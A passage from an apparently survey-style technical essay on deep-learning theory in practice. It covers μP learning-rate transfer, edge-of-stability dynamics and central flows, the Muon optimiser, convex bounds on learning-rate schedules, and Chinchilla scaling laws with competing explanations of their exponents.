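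Large developers have adopted μP or something like it. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that use variants of μP, including ones from Cohere and the Falcon team. Meta used its own technique, MetaP, for Llama 4, and configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used μP. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the work on μP but doesn't disclose the model's training method. Researchers have since extended μP to image generators in *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) and to models that combine transformers with state-space models in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026).

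### Whether engineers needed the theory

In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), a critique of Simon and colleagues' forecast, Chan writes that theory has brought little practical benefit, with μP the notable exception. But Chan adds that people can derive such rules by experiment or from toy models, and that the deep-learning engineers Chan had talked to did not find academic theory useful for language models.

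The point about toy models is fair. The calculation with u's and v's uses only school algebra, and an engineer could apply μP without knowing anything about infinite-width limits. But it was theorists who published that calculation, after learning from the general theory what to look for. Engineers had been guessing settings for large models from small ones for years, with what Yang and colleagues describe as hit-or-miss results. The general theory also shows, as the toy model does not, that every stable and non-trivial scaling leads to one of two kinds of limit, one where features freeze and one where they evolve. An engineer who wants feature learning therefore knows which kind to choose.

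Chan later softened the criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, after tracing μP to earlier mean-field work, including studies of how signals pass through random networks. This history is good evidence against the suggestion that μP was one clever person's lucky find, but not against the claim that experiments could have led to the same result.

The best evidence for that claim comes from Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*. They trained models with between 550 million and 3 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the best learning rates:

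learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the model's size lowers the best rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%. They then compared the formula with μP on new models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The models that used the fitted rate scored clearly higher on tests of general knowledge in English and Chinese.

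This result is important, but it doesn't test the width rule alone. The small model used for μP had seen only about 200 billion tokens, so the researchers needed additional rules to adjust for longer training, and the 12-billion-parameter model was deeper as well as wider. The fault may lie in those additional rules or in the change in depth. Still, engineers have to scale width, depth and training length together, and in this case curve-fitting worked better.

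### Why transfer works at ordinary widths

The original theory describes what happens as width tends to infinity, so it doesn't guarantee that a width of 256 is enough. Yang and colleagues pointed out a deeper puzzle, which is that transfer is useful only because the best learning rate settles down at a much smaller width than the loss does. The small network must be wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled down, but if its loss had settled down too, there would be no reason to train a larger one.

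Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, turned this into an exact condition. Suppose that at width n the loss is about n^(−α) above its infinite-width value, and the best learning rate is about n^(−β) away from its own limit. Because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, a small error in the learning rate raises the loss only in proportion to the square of the error. This increase therefore shrinks as n^(−2β), and tuning a small model works better than tuning the large one directly, for the same computing budget, when 2β is greater than α.

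For example, suppose a hundredfold increase in width cuts the remaining loss gap by a factor of 10. If it cuts the learning-rate error by a factor of 10 too, the harm from that error falls by a factor of 100, and transfer works well. If it cuts the error by a factor of only about 3.2, the harm falls by a factor of 10, and transfer has no advantage.

μP does not guarantee that the condition holds. In one artificial task, the best learning rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, so the value found on narrower networks was wrong for wider ones. For real language models, Ghosh and colleagues suggest that each update has a few dominant directions, which account for most of the fall in loss and look much the same at every width. The many remaining directions make wider models better but hardly affect the best learning rate. Their measurements on transformers trained with Adam fit this account.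 With a newer optimiser called Muon, the improvement was spread over many more directions.

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate converges to a fixed value above zero as the width n grows. After one training step, its distance from that value shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2), so a hundredfold increase in width reduces the distance by a factor of about ten or more. For a single example with an input of standard size, the limit is 1/L, where L is the number of trained layers, which agrees with the ½ in the two-layer calculation. Hayou also proved that the best rate does not converge to a fixed value above zero under standard settings or the lazy scaling. The proof covers only linear networks, which have no curve σ, so although it shows that transfer can happen in a deep network, it does not guarantee transfer in a transformer.

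Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, looked for an explanation in the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the steepest-curving direction. Sharpness limits how large a step gradient descent can safely take. Under μP, it followed almost the same path during training at every width, even though the losses grew increasingly different. Under the lazy scaling, it fell as networks got wider, and learning rates didn't transfer. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation.

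Other experiments suggest that μP often works for reasons other than those in its derivation. The 1/n rule for Adam assumes that each weight update lines up with the layer's inputs, so that n small changes add up in full. Kosson and colleagues found that in language models this assumption holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, the updates affect a layer's output no more than the weights do, relative to their size, so wider layers no longer need proportionally smaller updates.

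Weight decay then determines the size of the updates relative to the weights. It shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, where λ is another hyperparameter, and in the long run the relative size of the updates depends only on the product ηλ. Several groups had found that learning rates transfer well only if they raise λ by the same factor by which μP lowers η. This keeps the product constant and eventually cancels μP's own rule. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP works mainly as a warmup, a period of smaller steps at the start, and they could largely replace it with a stronger explicit warmup. μP's aim of making a layer's output change at the same relative rate at every width still looks right, but the theory's account of how to achieve it is wrong for most of a long training run.

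Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, also found that much of μP is unnecessary. With Adam and weight decay, μP differs from standard settings in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations on models with up to about a billion parameters. Raising the learning rate of the embedding layer was enough to match full μP. Their standard settings already divided every learning rate by the width, so the experiment did not test that rule. Yang and colleagues had warned in 2022 that dividing all the rates this way would stop word embeddings from learning. Kalra and Barkeshli observed that a slow embedding layer also made training unstable, which Yang and colleagues had not predicted.

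Zhou and colleagues, however, found no significant benefit from giving the embedding layer or any other part of their models a separate learning rate. They used a different kind of transformer, in which only some of the weights are active for each token, and trained their models for much longer, but nobody has yet established which difference matters.

### The three tests

μP predicts how the best learning rate will change with width before anyone trains the large network. An engineer still has to find the starting value by experiment, and μP doesn't predict the loss. The theory of lazy networks does predict test error, but for a kind of network that learns no features.

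μP does better on the decision test than any of the generalisation bounds. Engineers have used it to set learning rates for expensive training runs, and it gave them a reason to treat the layers of a network differently from one another. Some of them could have got similar results by fitting a curve, but the theory gave them a recipe they could try without first running many experiments.

The evidence that μP works for large models is mixed. Developers have used μP-style rules on some very large systems, but the only proof covers linear networks, the derivation's assumptions fail during long training runs, and a fitted formula beat μP at 12 billion parameters. Before an expensive run, an engineer would be wise to check the predicted learning rate on models of several sizes.

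## Gradient descent at the edge of stability

In 2021, experimenters published a simple law of training, the edge of stability, that contradicted standard optimisation theory. Theorists then explained a good part of it, whereas with μP they had worked out the rule first and tested it afterwards. The law concerns sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction.

### The threshold

Take a loss with a single weight, L = ½ax². Its lowest point is at x = 0, its gradient is ax, and its curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, is a. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

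xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηaxₜ = (1 − ηa)xₜ

With η = 0.1, a curvature of 19 multiplies the error by −0.9 at each step, and a curvature of 21 multiplies it by −1.1. Both runs jump back and forth across the minimum, but after 50 steps an initial error of 1 has shrunk to about 0.005 in the first and grown to about 117 in the second. The threshold is a curvature of 2/η, which is 20 here. If a quadratic loss has many weights, each main direction of curvature behaves like a separate one-weight problem, so the sharpest direction determines whether training is stable.

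A network's loss is not quadratic, but textbook analysis covers it with a result called the descent lemma. If the sharpness never exceeds ℓ, every step lowers the loss by at least

½η(2 − ηℓ) × (length of the gradient)²

The guarantee is strongest at η = 1/ℓ and disappears at η = 2/ℓ, so the traditional advice was to measure the sharpness and keep the learning rate below 2/sharpness.

### The 2021 experiments

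Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tested whether networks behave as the textbook theory predicts. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training examples and so involves no randomness. Hardly anyone trains networks this way, but it is the simplest case and the one where the theory should work best.

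They trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the threshold is 200. The sharpness rose steadily to 200. The weights then swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, more widely each time, as the quadratic calculation predicts. About 215 steps later, the loss jumped. But training did not diverge. The loss soon started falling again, with many small rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

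The same thing happened with other learning rates and many other network designs, including a transformer trained on text. When the researchers cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately started climbing again and levelled off near 300. Cohen and colleagues call the climb progressive sharpening and the plateau the edge of stability. Other researchers had seen parts of this before, and Jastrzębski and colleagues had more or less conjectured it in 2020, but they had not run the full-batch experiments that make it so clear.

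An engineer could avoid the edge by using a small enough learning rate, but training would take many more steps. In one standard image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when nothing restrained it. Staying below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas the network finished training in 329 steps with a learning rate of 0.16. The traditional advice to keep resetting the learning rate to 1 divided by the current sharpness also did badly. It was clearly worse than fixing the rate at 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the fixed rate often made the loss go up.

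The descent lemma is still correct for losses whose sharpness stays below 2/η, but that assumption fails for the networks people train, as does the small-class condition behind classical generalisation bounds.

### Why training does not blow up

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the mechanism that rescues training. A loss with two variables is enough to show it:

L = ½sx² − s

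This describes a valley. The variable x is the distance from the valley floor, and s is the position along the valley. The floor drops as s increases, but the walls get steeper, because s is also their curvature. Gradient descent gives

x → (1 − ηs)x

s → s + η(1 − ½x²)

With η = 0.1, s = 20 and x = 0.1 at the start, the run goes like this:

| Step | Distance from the floor (ignoring its sign) | Curvature s |
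|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 21.0 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 22.2 |
| 32 | 4.6 | 19.8 |
| 38 | 1.0 | 16.6 |

1. **Sharpening.** Near the floor, x² is negligible and the downhill direction leads along the valley, so the curvature rises by about 0.1 per step.
2. **Blow-up.** Above a curvature of 20, each step carries the weights to the opposite wall and a little higher up.
3. **Self-stabilisation.** Once x exceeds √2, or about 1.4, the term ½x² is greater than 1 and s starts to fall. High on a wall, the quickest way down includes moving back to where the walls are less steep.
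4. **Return.** When the curvature is below 20 again, the swings shrink, and the cycle starts over.

The descent lemma doesn't capture this because it uses only an upper bound on the curvature. The correction comes from changes in the curvature, which appear in the third-order term of the loss's Taylor expansion. Damian and colleagues derived equations of the same form for general losses. They proved that, under some conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path it would take if it were constrained to keep the sharpness at or below 2/η. Two of these conditions are restrictive. The sharpness must keep tending to rise, and only one direction may be at the threshold, although in real networks several often reach it together.

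*Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rigorously analyses a very simple function and explains why training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

### Central flows

When several directions are unstable, the swings along them interact and can become chaotic. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) models the average position of the weights over a short stretch of steps instead of following each swing.

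For one unstable direction u, the derivation is short. Let w be the averaged position and x the current displacement along u. The gradient at the actual weights is approximately

∇L(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w)

where S is the sharpness and ∇S is the direction in which it rises fastest. The displacement is positive about as much as it is negative, so the middle term averages to zero. The last one does not, because x² is never negative. If σ² is the average of x², the averaged weights follow the equation

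dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

This is ordinary descent plus a penalty on sharpness that nobody put there. Only σ² is unknown, and in the experiments the sharpness stays at 2/η. Only one value of σ² achieves that:

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L) / ‖∇S‖²

In the valley example this equals 2. The actual distance from the floor swings between less than 0.1 and more than 4, but over any cycle that ends at the curvature where it began, x² has to average 2. (The valley also leaves out something important. Its only way downhill is towards steeper walls, so training there gets stuck at the edge. A network has a great many other directions in which the loss can keep falling.)

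The full version handles any number of unstable directions, and Cohen and colleagues call the resulting path a central flow. They compared it with full-batch training of six kinds of network, including a transformer, on a subset of CIFAR-10 and a synthetic sorting task. The central flow generally stayed close to the real weights, while the usual smooth approximation, which has no sharpness penalty, drifted away once training reached the edge of stability. The central flow also predicted the average loss and the size of the swings, even when the individual swings looked erratic.

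The match is imperfect, and it gets worse at high learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with kinked activation functions, such as the popular ReLU. It is often worse with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, than with squared error. The derivation is also informal, and the case for it rests on the experiments.

The flows cover gradient descent and two adaptive methods: RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and a simplified RMSProp with one step size for the whole network. RMSProp's oscillations help it train faster by steering it towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps. When the researchers deleted the curvature penalty from the RMSProp flow, it moved into sharper regions, took smaller steps and trained more slowly. This was surprising because theorists usually say that adaptive methods adjust their steps to whatever curvature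 they meet. In plain gradient descent, the oscillations slow the descent because the penalty removes part of the downhill motion.

### What is still missing

All these accounts assume that sharpness tends to rise during training, but nobody has a general explanation for why it does. In the 2021 experiments this tendency was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and it vanishes in the infinitely wide lazy limit, so it probably has something to do with feature learning. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that sharpening occurs only if the sharpness at which training would settle is higher than the initial sharpness and the effective learning rate leaves room for it to rise. This condition is useful, but it doesn't explain what causes sharpening. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the 2/η threshold in a new way, from a single function of two consecutive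 positions of the weights.

Random batches are a bigger gap in the theory, because practically everyone uses them. With small batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at 2/η or at any other value the 2021 researchers could calculate from the settings. But higher learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower, which suggests a related mechanism. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) is one of several attempts to find the corresponding law. Cohen, Damian and colleagues are not sure that training with random batches even has a smooth path at its centre.

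The edge of stability keeps networks out of the sharpest regions, but the evidence so far doesn't show that this explains why they generalise. The 2021 paper explicitly claims no link between its measure of sharpness and generalisation. The central-flow paper notes that good generalisation requires high learning rates in some settings, but that the best results usually need small batches as well, which its theory doesn't cover.

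### Muon, an optimiser from a matrix norm

The study of the edge has mostly explained existing methods. Another branch of optimisation theory helped produce a new one.

"Steepest descent" is ambiguous until somebody says how to measure the size of a step. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, write the general problem as choosing the weight change Δw that minimises

g·Δw + (λ/2)‖Δw‖²

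where g is the gradient and λ sets how heavily to penalise large steps. With ordinary length as the norm ‖ ‖, the answer is plain gradient descent. If the norm is instead the largest change to any single weight, the answer moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the signs of the gradient. Adam does exactly this once its running averages are switched off.

Both choices ignore the fact that a layer's weights form a matrix W, which multiplies the layer's inputs. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch any input, so it measures how much a weight change can alter what the layer does. For a single linear layer with squared error and suitably scaled inputs, Bernstein and Newhouse prove that

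new loss ≤ old loss + ⟨G, ΔW⟩ + ½(inputs/outputs)‖ΔW‖²

where G is the gradient matrix, ⟨G, ΔW⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up, the fraction is the number of inputs over the number of outputs, and ‖ ‖ is the spectral norm. They then pick the ΔW that makes this upper limit as low as possible. To find it, write G as UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists how strongly G stretches inputs in each of its main directions. The best step has the direction −UVᵀ, which keeps the directions and makes all the stretching factors equal.

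Suppose the gradient matrix has rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). It stretches the input (1, 1) tenfold and shrinks (1, −1) to a tenth. Leaving aside the minus sign and the overall step size, the three methods change the layer's output as follows:

| Method | Rows of the update | Change for input (1, 1) | Change for input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (5.05, 4.95), (4.95, 5.05) | (10, 10) | (0.1, −0.1) |
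| Signs only | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Equal stretching | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

Gradient descent learns about the second input a hundred times more slowly than about the first. The sign method learns nothing about the second input, while equal stretching learns about both at the same rate.

Muon applies this rule to a running average of gradients. Computing U and V exactly at every step would be slow, so it pushes the stretching factors close to 1 with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, known as Newton–Schulz iterations. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the method uses training examples over 30% more efficiently and adds less than 3% to the running time.

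Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, then used Muon to train a model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot first had to add weight decay and adjust the size of the updates. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon, and cites a finding that Muon is twice as compute-efficient as AdamW, the version of Adam that had long been standard.

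### How much of Muon came from theory

Much of Muon came from theory. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) traces the idea to 2015, when Carlson and colleagues used the spectral norm to train an older type of network. Bernstein and Newhouse, two of Muon's creators, write in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning* (2025) that Muon used their methods. Its central step solves a stated mathematical problem, so finding it by trial and error would be unlikely, though possible. An earlier optimiser called Shampoo, which has a different theoretical origin, reduces to the same step without its accumulated history.

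Other parts of Muon's success owe less to the derivation. The inequality covers a single linear layer, not a transformer, and Bernstein and Newhouse say that the precise role of running averages may still be an open problem. Much of the remaining theory came after people were already using Muon. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* shows that Muon with weight decay implicitly limits the spectral norm of the weights, and researchers did not prove until 2026 that the version with Newton–Schulz iterations converges. This later theory may well lead to improvements, but nobody needed it to build Muon.

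Theory also doesn't reliably tell engineers when to use Muon. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) finds that Muon usually makes fast early progress and then slows down, and warns that practitioners without guidance may commit large budgets to the wrong optimiser. Engineers tend to decide by experiment. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese language models, reports a pilot on about 25 billion tokens. The developers adopted Muon because the gradients were steadier, but they used it only for the attention and feed-forward layers and kept AdamW for the rest. PyTorch, a widely used programming library, includes Muon with three rules for scaling its learning rate and lets the user choose.

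### Convex theory and learning-rate schedules

Engineers rarely keep the learning rate constant. For years the usual schedule lowered it along a cosine curve. A newer one, warmup-stable-decay, raises the rate briefly, holds it constant and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown, during which the loss drops abruptly. Both schedules came from experiments.

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, found the same drop in an old-fashioned place. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, possibly with kinks, and has no separate valleys to get trapped in. For such losses, theorists can bound how far the final weights are from the best achievable loss under any schedule. Let D be the distance from the start to the best weights, G a limit on the size of the gradients and T the number of steps. With the best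 constant learning rate, the bound is

(DG/√T) × √(1 + 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(T−1))

The sum grows like the logarithm of T. A cooldown over a fixed share of the run removes the logarithm. For 100,000 steps, ignoring warmup, the factor multiplying DG/√T is about 3.6 with a constant rate, 2.7 with a cooldown over the last 20% of the run, and 2.0 if the rate falls in a straight line from start to finish. Plotted over time, the bound closely resembles the loss curve of a real language model, including the sudden drop.

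So far this is another explanation after the fact, but Schaipp and colleagues also used the bound to choose settings. For extending a run whose learning rate was tuned for 50,000 steps, the theory gives a factor by which to multiply the rate during the extra steps. The factor is 0.525 if the run becomes twice as long and 0.375 if it becomes four times as long. On models with 124 million and 210 million parameters, this lowered the loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving the rate alone. Matching that improvement without changing the rate would have taken 6–7% more training. The theory also predicted that the best rate for a straight-line schedule is about twice the best rate for a 20% cooldown, and a sweep on the smaller model matched this almost exactly.

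The match is puzzling because the theorem assumes a convex loss and plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas networks' losses are not convex and the language models were trained with AdamW. The researchers say they cannot explain it. They found that the drop in the bound is clearest when the gradients stay large throughout training, as they do when weights bounce between the walls of a valley. In that picture, a cooldown lets the weights settle towards the floor. Cohen, Damian and colleagues compare the loss along their central flow to the loss after lowering the learning rate. The two theories may describe the same thing, but nobody has derived one from the other.

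### The three tests

The 2/η law makes an unusually good prediction. It gives the value at which sharpness will level off from the learning rate alone, for many different networks trained with full-batch gradient descent. Central flows predict far more, but running them step by step from the same starting weights takes much more computation than training the network. The convex bound correctly predicted the ratios between learning rates before the experiments were run, but engineers still have to find the first rate by trial.

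Muon passes the decision test about as well as μP does, since developers have trained expensive models with its mathematically derived update rule. The schedule results offer a smaller saving to anyone who extends a run. Research on the edge of stability has mainly removed a bad reason for keeping learning rates low, one that most engineers were already ignoring. Simon and colleagues count theoretically motivated optimisers among theory's practical benefits so far, and Muon is evidence for that claim.

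The method has been used on larger models than the mathematics covers. Muon works at the scale of DeepSeek-V4, but the inequality behind it covers only a single linear layer. Schaipp and colleagues tested models only up to 210 million parameters. Central flows take too much computation for all but small networks, and they leave out momentum and random batches, which nearly all large training runs use.

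## Scaling laws and the missing theory of data

After choosing an optimiser and a learning rate, engineers must also decide how large a network to build and how much text to train it on. For the biggest models, this decision commits a great deal of money before anyone can see the result. Engineers base it on scaling laws, but theorists still disagree about why these laws hold.

### The Chinchilla formula

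The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the loss on new text in nats per token. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents determine how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters reduces the second term by about a fifth and doesn't change the other two.

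Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that an earlier model, Gopher, was four times too large for its computing budget and should have been trained on four times as much text. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher.

The formula's published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors where it should have added them up. The paper had also rounded the exponents too much. The original constants below are the unrounded ones, and the last three rows apply each fit to Chinchilla itself:

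| | Original fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Loss from finite size | 0.0852 | 0.0815 |
| Loss from finite data | 0.1423 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.9209 | 1.9739 |

The two totals are close, but the fits imply different ways to split compute between model size and data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with fixed compute, a model twice as large gets half as much text. The split is best when α times the size term equals β times the data term, because a small shift either way then doesn't reduce the loss. With the refitted constants, both products are about 0.028 for Chinchilla, so its 20 tokens per parameter were about right. With the original constants, the products are 0.029 and 0.041, which implies that a smaller model trained on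 more text would have done better. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter. That conflicts with the other two methods in the original paper, while the refit agrees with them.

The fits' predictions differ far more for larger computing budgets. The original constants imply that reaching a loss of 1.90 takes about 1.7 times Chinchilla's computing budget, while the refitted ones imply about 36 times. The difference comes mainly from the floor, E, which is 1.69 in the original fit and 1.82 in the refitted one. A loss of 1.90 is quite close to the higher floor, and a power law approaches its floor very slowly.

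### How developers use the law, and where it fails

The history of these laws gives reason not to read too much into a good fit. Kaplan and colleagues published an earlier set in 2020 that favoured larger models and less text. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), later researchers traced much of the disagreement with Chinchilla to details such as whether to count the embedding layer's parameters and how long the warmup lasts. The same paper finds that Chinchilla's recommended balance between model size and data holds under a range of perturbations to the analysis.

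Developers now often depart from that advice on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed *training* budget, but a popular model also costs money every time somebody uses it. By the refitted formula, a model half of Chinchilla's size would reach the same loss with about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take about 30% more computation, but running it would take only about half as much, which is a good trade for a developer with many users.

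Forecasting the loss itself is harder than choosing a good balance. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the formula to all the main Chinchilla data, and it matched well. They then fitted it only to the runs that used less computation and predicted the larger ones, with up to 50 times the computation of the largest run in the fit. These predictions were noticeably worse, and they got worse still as the gap in computation grew.

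Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) also found, in *Ambiguous Fits*, that very different constants can fit the same data about equally well. They fitted four published collections of training runs in the usual way, searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and compared the resulting forecasts for budgets up to 300 times the largest in the data. The forecasts of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection. Some of this disagreement was due to poor fitting, since the standard method's error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But better fitting doesn't always help, because on artificial data two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still disagreed by a factor of about 75.

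Their remedy is an algorithm that divides the space of possible constants into boxes and calculates the smallest error that any constants in each box could achieve. It discards the boxes whose error is provably too high and splits the rest. The remaining boxes give a guaranteed range for the forecasts of all the nearly optimal fits. This is a sensible use of worst-case theory because the guarantee has to cover only a curve with five constants, not a network with billions. The guarantee still depends on the formula having the right shape.

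The supply of text is also limited, but the formula assumes fresh data. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes an urgent need for a theory of training on the same data several times.

### Four explanations of the power laws

Deriving the exponents would help with extrapolation, because it would leave fewer constants to fit. Theorists have proposed several mechanisms.

A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but realistic photographs may lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions, d. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) describes a network as performing regression on that surface. If a network with N parameters divides the surface into about N patches and fits a flat piece to each, every patch is about N^(−1/d) across. The error of a flat fit grows with the square of that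 width, and the loss is the square of the error, so the loss scales as N^(−4/d). In 20 dimensions the exponent would be 0.2, so halving the loss above the floor would take 32 times as many parameters.

Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this with artificial "teacher" networks, where they could choose d, and also tested it on image classifiers and language models. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) found that merging an image dataset's classes into broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, as one would expect if the exponent depends on the images and not on the particular task. For Chinchilla, the formula would imply a dimension of about 12, which is hard to interpret without an independent measurement of the dimension of text.

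Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network learns separate skills, starting with those needed most often in its data. If the kth most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−s), a network with room for N skills loses accuracy on all the rarer ones, whose total frequency is proportional to N^(−(s − 1)). An s of 1.35 therefore gives a size exponent of 0.35. If each skill also takes a fixed number of examples to learn, D tokens are enough for about D^(1/s) skills, and the data exponent is (s − 1)/s, or 0.26.

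The original Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, were fairly close to this pattern. The refitted exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, are not close to it, and their standard errors are only about 0.02. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that theorists had used the original estimates in their explanations, so the curve-fitting error also affected the evidence for theories. Mathematicians have proved versions of the skills account for several artificial tasks, but there is no agreed list of skills whose frequencies they could count in real text.

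**Power-law spectra.** The third account treats training as linear regression, or as a kernel method with fixed features. Suppose the ith direction in the data has variance proportional to i^(−q) and accounts for a share of the signal proportional to i^(−p). A model with N parameters captures only the first N directions, which leaves an error proportional to N^(−(p − 1)). Gradient descent learns the high-variance directions first, so with a limited amount of data D it learns only about D^(1/q) of them, which leaves an error proportional to D^(−(p − 1)/q). These are the two power laws in Chinchilla's formula. With p = 1.35 and q = 1.2, the exponents are 0.35 and 0.29.

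The account therefore explains the shape of the formula, but p and q usually come from fitting the loss curves. Li and Maddison have made it more useful by restoring a term that the Chinchilla formula leaves out, the noise from estimating gradients on random batches. Their model appears to be the first of its kind to predict how batch size affects the loss. In their experiments, on models with up to 2 billion parameters, it extrapolated better than the Chinchilla formula to budgets up to 1,000 times larger than those it was fitted on. The underlying mathematics still describes a much simpler learner. As *High-Dimensional Statistics* notes, rigorous scaling theory now covers linear regression, random features and some shallow networks, but not transformers.

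**Features that share directions.** A language model represents tokens and concepts as directions in a space whose number of dimensions, m, is the model's width. It needs far more directions than it has dimensions, so they overlap, which researchers call superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that this overlap produces a scaling law. For n directions of length 1, geometry requires that the largest overlap be at least

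√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

When n is much larger than m, the minimum overlap between features is about 1/√m. Interference between features adds to the loss in proportion to the square of the overlap, or 1/m. With 50,000 tokens, the minimum overlap is 0.031 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.022 in 2,000, so doubling the dimensions cuts the squared overlap by about half.

Liu and colleagues tested this in a small network that compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it. When they discouraged sharing, the network kept only the most common features and the loss followed the skills formula. When they encouraged it, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. They measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in four families of open language models with up to about 70 billion parameters, and the Chinchilla data imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Both values are close to 1, though a little low.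 Wider models are usually deeper too, and the theory covers only the loss from representing features, so the extra layers may account for part of the agreement.

### Are the exponents always one-third?

In the dimension, skills and spectral accounts, the exponents depend on the data. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the exponents are practically fixed for current language models. They combine the 1/m law for width with a similar law for depth, in which the layers reduce the error much as averaging many estimates would. A transformer with width m and ℓ layers has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. If m and ℓ grow in proportion, N grows as m³, and the losses due to width and depth both fall as N^(−1/3).

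The exponent for data is also one-third, but for a different reason. A language model uses a function called softmax to turn scores into probabilities. As its predictions become confident, the gradients shrink, so that the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. When each step uses fresh text, training time is roughly proportional to D.

Both refitted Chinchilla exponents are within two standard errors of one-third, which is good support for this view, but Simon and colleagues write that the observed exponents do not look like simple fractions. The published estimates are not precise enough to settle this, and Liu and Gore left out runs with too little training, which did not follow their law. They accept that the hypothesis needs more verification. If it is right, theorists should concentrate on the coefficients, such as A and B, which determine the best model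 shape and number of tokens per parameter.

### Predicting an exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, took the opposite approach and calculated the data exponent from two measured properties of text. The first is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. The second is how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the reader sees more of the preceding text. The argument runs as follows:

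1. **Correlations.** For tokens n places apart, the strength of the correlation falls as n^(−c).
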